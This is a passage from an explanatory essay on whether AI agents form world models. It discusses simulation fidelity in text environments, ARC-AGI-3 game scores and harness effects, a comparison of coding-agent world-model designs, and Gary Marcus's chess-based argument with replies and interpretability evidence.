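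Errors could still add up over a whole task despite high accuracy on single steps. The researchers therefore had agents complete whole tasks in environments simulated by the fine-tuned Qwen model, then repeated the same actions in the real environments. They divided the success rate of the repeated actions by the agent's ordinary success rate. The average ratio was 0.96 in ALFWorld, 0.91 in ScienceWorld and 0.92 in TextWorld, but only 0.67 in WebShop. When they started the WebShop simulation with real search results, the ratio for GPT-4o rose from 0.56 to almost 1. The model had apparently learned how the shop works but could not predict which products a search would return.

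The ratio also depended on which agents produced the training data. When the model was trained on 4,000 ScienceWorld episodes by GPT-4o, the ratio for the weaker GPT-4o-mini was 0.49. It rose to 0.81 when the 4,000 episodes came from four different agents, none of them GPT-4o-mini. The more varied episodes, like random games of Othello, probably included more of the situations that an unskilled player gets into.

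These predictions can help an agent avoid a mistake that it can't undo. In WebShop, buying a product ends the task, so Li and colleagues let agents simulate a purchase first and buy only if the model predicted success. With up to ten checks, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 29.4 to 34.9 per cent. GPT-5 gained less than three points with up to ten checks and only half a point with up to 50. Agents also did better in ScienceWorld if they practised predicting the environment before learning to act in it. That gain need not come from correct predictions, since Che and colleagues found that practice with mismatched observations helped almost as much in similar environments.

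### Unfamiliar games

In ScienceWorld, a model can draw on what it has read about thermometers and plants. The ARC Prize Foundation tried to remove this advantage with the games described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Each game appears as a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, and the player has at most a few keys, an undo button and a way to select a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to work out what the actions do and what counts as winning. The designers avoided words, numbers and recognizable pictures. They also used a compression test to reject pairs of games that were too similar. A pair failed if one program could solve both games and was at most half as long as two separate solutions.

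At least two of ten people solved each game completely on their first encounter with it. The score for each level is the square of the ratio of human actions to agent actions, so if people need 10 actions and the agent needs 100, the agent gets 1 per cent. Later levels count for more, so an agent that matches human efficiency on the first of five levels and gets no further scores 6.7 per cent for the game.

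When the benchmark appeared in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent on the semi-private games, which are not available to the public. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 per cent in September with the foundation's Standard harness, the software that connects a model to a task. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives 7.8 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol with the same harness.

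On the Standard harness, a model decides which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations. Astra scored up to 99.9 per cent with it. At the "low" reasoning setting, Astra scored 17.5 per cent on the Standard harness and 98.0 per cent on the Provider Adapter harness. The higher score shows that Astra can work out the rules of a new game at this setting, which the lower score alone might lead a reader to doubt. It also shows that Astra loses something between turns when it has only its notes. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol.

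A harness can also contain the knowledge that a test is supposed to measure. In one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero by itself and 97.1 per cent with a harness that researchers had designed around a few of the public games. In another game, it scored zero with or without the harness.

### What success in a new game adds

Good results on familiar tasks could come from stored answers, or from cues that happen to match the right answer in the training data. Neither explanation works well for a game that a model has never encountered. Luck doesn't explain the results either, because the designers checked that a million random moves were not enough to complete any level after the first. With the Provider Adapter harness, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, so it must have learned much about how each game works from a few moves.

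It is less certain that the games are new to a model. *ARC-AGI-3* cites a suspicious case from the earlier ARC puzzles, in which Gemini 3 matched numbers to the correct colours although its prompt never gave the colour code. A company could also train a model on many games of the same kind. The private games are deliberately different from the public ones, which makes such training less useful, but they all share a format and a few basic ideas such as objects, gravity and symmetry.

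In an analysis of 160 attempts by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, ARC Prize found that an agent sometimes completed an early level without learning a rule that it could use on later ones. In other cases, the agent noticed what an action did in one place but did not work out the correct general rule. Levels that build on one another reveal these failures better than a single test does. But each level has only one goal, so an outsider could infer much less from an agent's winning moves than the theorems guarantee for agents with many goals.

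Astra's notes look like a written world model. One of them reads "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which records the time, the player's position, whether the player is carrying anything and which way the player is facing. Others list, in order, planned changes to a mechanism. On the Standard harness, earlier discoveries presumably affect later moves mainly through these notes. One could test this by changing "west" to "east" and checking whether the next move changes accordingly. ARC Prize describes the notes but does not report such an experiment.

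### Whether agents need a world model they can run

In a further test with a separate harness, Astra could also write and run code. For a maze with guards, it wrote programs for navigation, combat and the guards' movements, and another program that compared its predictions with what happened. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, examined whether such programs are what makes agents succeed. The study compared four versions of a coding agent on the 25 public games:

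- The first had to keep a written description of the game's rules.
- The second also had to maintain a program that simulates the game and another that plans moves.
- The third received regular prompts to simplify its programs, for instance by replacing special cases with general rules.
- The fourth also received tools for replaying every recorded attempt in its simulation, which had to reproduce each recorded picture cell by cell.

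| Model and reasoning effort | Description | Program | With simplification | With replay checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2% | 33.5% | 30.6% | 39.2% |
| GPT-5.4, very high | 40.7% | 44.7% | 53.1% | 53.7% |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9% | 51.2% | 58.4% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5, very high | 72.5% | 69.7% | 73.1% | 74.8% |

A better model or more reasoning often made a larger difference than the form of the world model. GPT-5.5 scored lower when it had to maintain a program. The version with replay checks had the best result in every row, but it used two to three times as many price-weighted tokens as the first version. In later runs with GPT-5.6 Sol and an updated harness, the agent with only a written description completed all 183 levels at the highest effort, using 41 per cent fewer actions than the human baseline.

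A program can pass the replay check and still be wrong. Suppose a block slides until it hits a wall, and the wall has been three cells away in every attempt so far. A program that always moves the block three cells reproduces the record but fails on the next level if the wall is at a different distance. The prompts to simplify and find general rules might help, but two equally simple rules can still fit the same record.

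The study shows that an agent can do without a permanent simulation, but not that it can do without a world model, because the first version also had to describe the rules and could write temporary programs at any time. The scores come from public games, some of which may have been in the newer models' training data, and the agents played each game only once per condition. Results for single games were erratic. On one game, GPT-5.5 at very high effort scored 4.8 per cent with replay checks and 90.6 per cent with just a description.

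### Marcus's argument from chess

In *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* (June 2025), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that language models have no proper world models. He defines a world model as a persistent, stable and updatable internal representation of things in some part of the world. A chess program has one because it stores which piece is on each square and updates this record after every move.

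Language models are trained on the rules of chess and the records of many games. Marcus thinks they can imitate opening moves because those moves occur so often in their data. By the middle of a game, there are too many possible positions for imitation to work, and models begin to make illegal moves. ChatGPT correctly explained that a queen can't jump over a knight, but it also made that move in a game. The computer scientist Mathieu Acher got o3, OpenAI's reasoning model at the time, to make illegal moves, once in only four moves and once in six. When Marcus played tic-tac-toe against Grok 3 with the letters y and z instead of X and O, he won in four moves, and Grok kept playing as if the game weren't over. In *LLMs are not like you and me*, he writes that models can't reliably use a world model even when someone gives them the rules.

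The illegal queen move is his best example because it separates knowing a rule from following it. A model that states the rule correctly must contain some information about it, so the illegal move shows that this information did not control the model's choice. The model could have lost track of the board, never represented it, or represented it correctly but failed to apply the rule. The taxi network that learned from random walks also makes illegal moves, largely because it mistakes its location on a mostly accurate map.

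*ChessBench* (2026), which names Claude.ai as its author, reports that Claude Opus chose a legal move 8 per cent of the time, and 73 per cent of the time when given a list of all legal moves. It concludes that the model lacks an adequate representation of the board. But choosing from a list requires no such representation, and the model still failed more than a quarter of the time, so some of its errors must have another cause. A report written by a chatbot is weak evidence, and the figures need independent confirmation.

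Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* presents a related view, that language models contain "bags of heuristics" which don't form a consistent whole. One of its main examples is the taxi experiment. When detours were forced on 1 per cent of moves, the share of valid routes fell from 99 to 66 per cent for the network trained on shortest routes, but the network trained on random walks did not get worse. The example therefore supports a conclusion about some networks and their training data rather than about language models in general.

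### Replies and evidence from inside the models

Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*, an early reply to Marcus, questions the standard he applies. It responds to an older version of his argument, in which ridiculous mistakes prove that a model can't represent the world. It argues that people have world models only in the sense that their messy patterns of thought approximate one when they work well. A five-year-old who answered Marcus's test questions also made mistakes. This weakens the inference from an occasional mistake to the absence of a world model, but gives no reason to think that language models have one.

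The results from new games are harder for Marcus to explain, because he attributed good play in the opening to imitation of familiar sequences. An agent that finishes an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than most people is not repeating stored move sequences from that game. He could reply that the agent succeeds because of its notes and programs, which are outside the network. They are explicit representations that the agent can update, close to what he has always recommended. On that view, Astra's success supports his claim that world models are necessary, but it counts against his claim that language models never form them, because the model wrote the notes and programs itself.

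Marcus also wrote that Othello was the only solid case of a world model inside such a system. Evidence from inside models has grown since then. For instance, Balcells, Lee and colleagues edited language models' encoded beliefs about a hidden process that the models had encountered only in the prompt, and this changed the models' predictions.

Other internal evidence is closer to Marcus's position. Several language models rely heavily on many narrow rules to do arithmetic. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues found that models can represent the layout of a grid from their prompt but then largely fail to use it. Marcus mentions a similar result by Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, in which language models encoded simple statements faithfully but did not decode them faithfully. He expects the encoding to fail too once the statements become more numerous and complex.

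Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Marcus notes that researchers at Google DeepMind use "world model" for a function that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. He wants something closer to a physics engine, with a separate representation of each object and its properties. Li and colleagues' fine-tuned model comes close to meeting the first definition in ALFWorld. Their tests examine only the model's output, so they don't show whether it has the internal representations that Marcus wants.

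The models with the best results are also the hardest to examine. Researchers could look inside Othello-GPT and the taxi networks because they had the weights. GPT-6 Astra solved nearly everything when run with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's reasoning between turns, but even ARC Prize could not see that reasoning.
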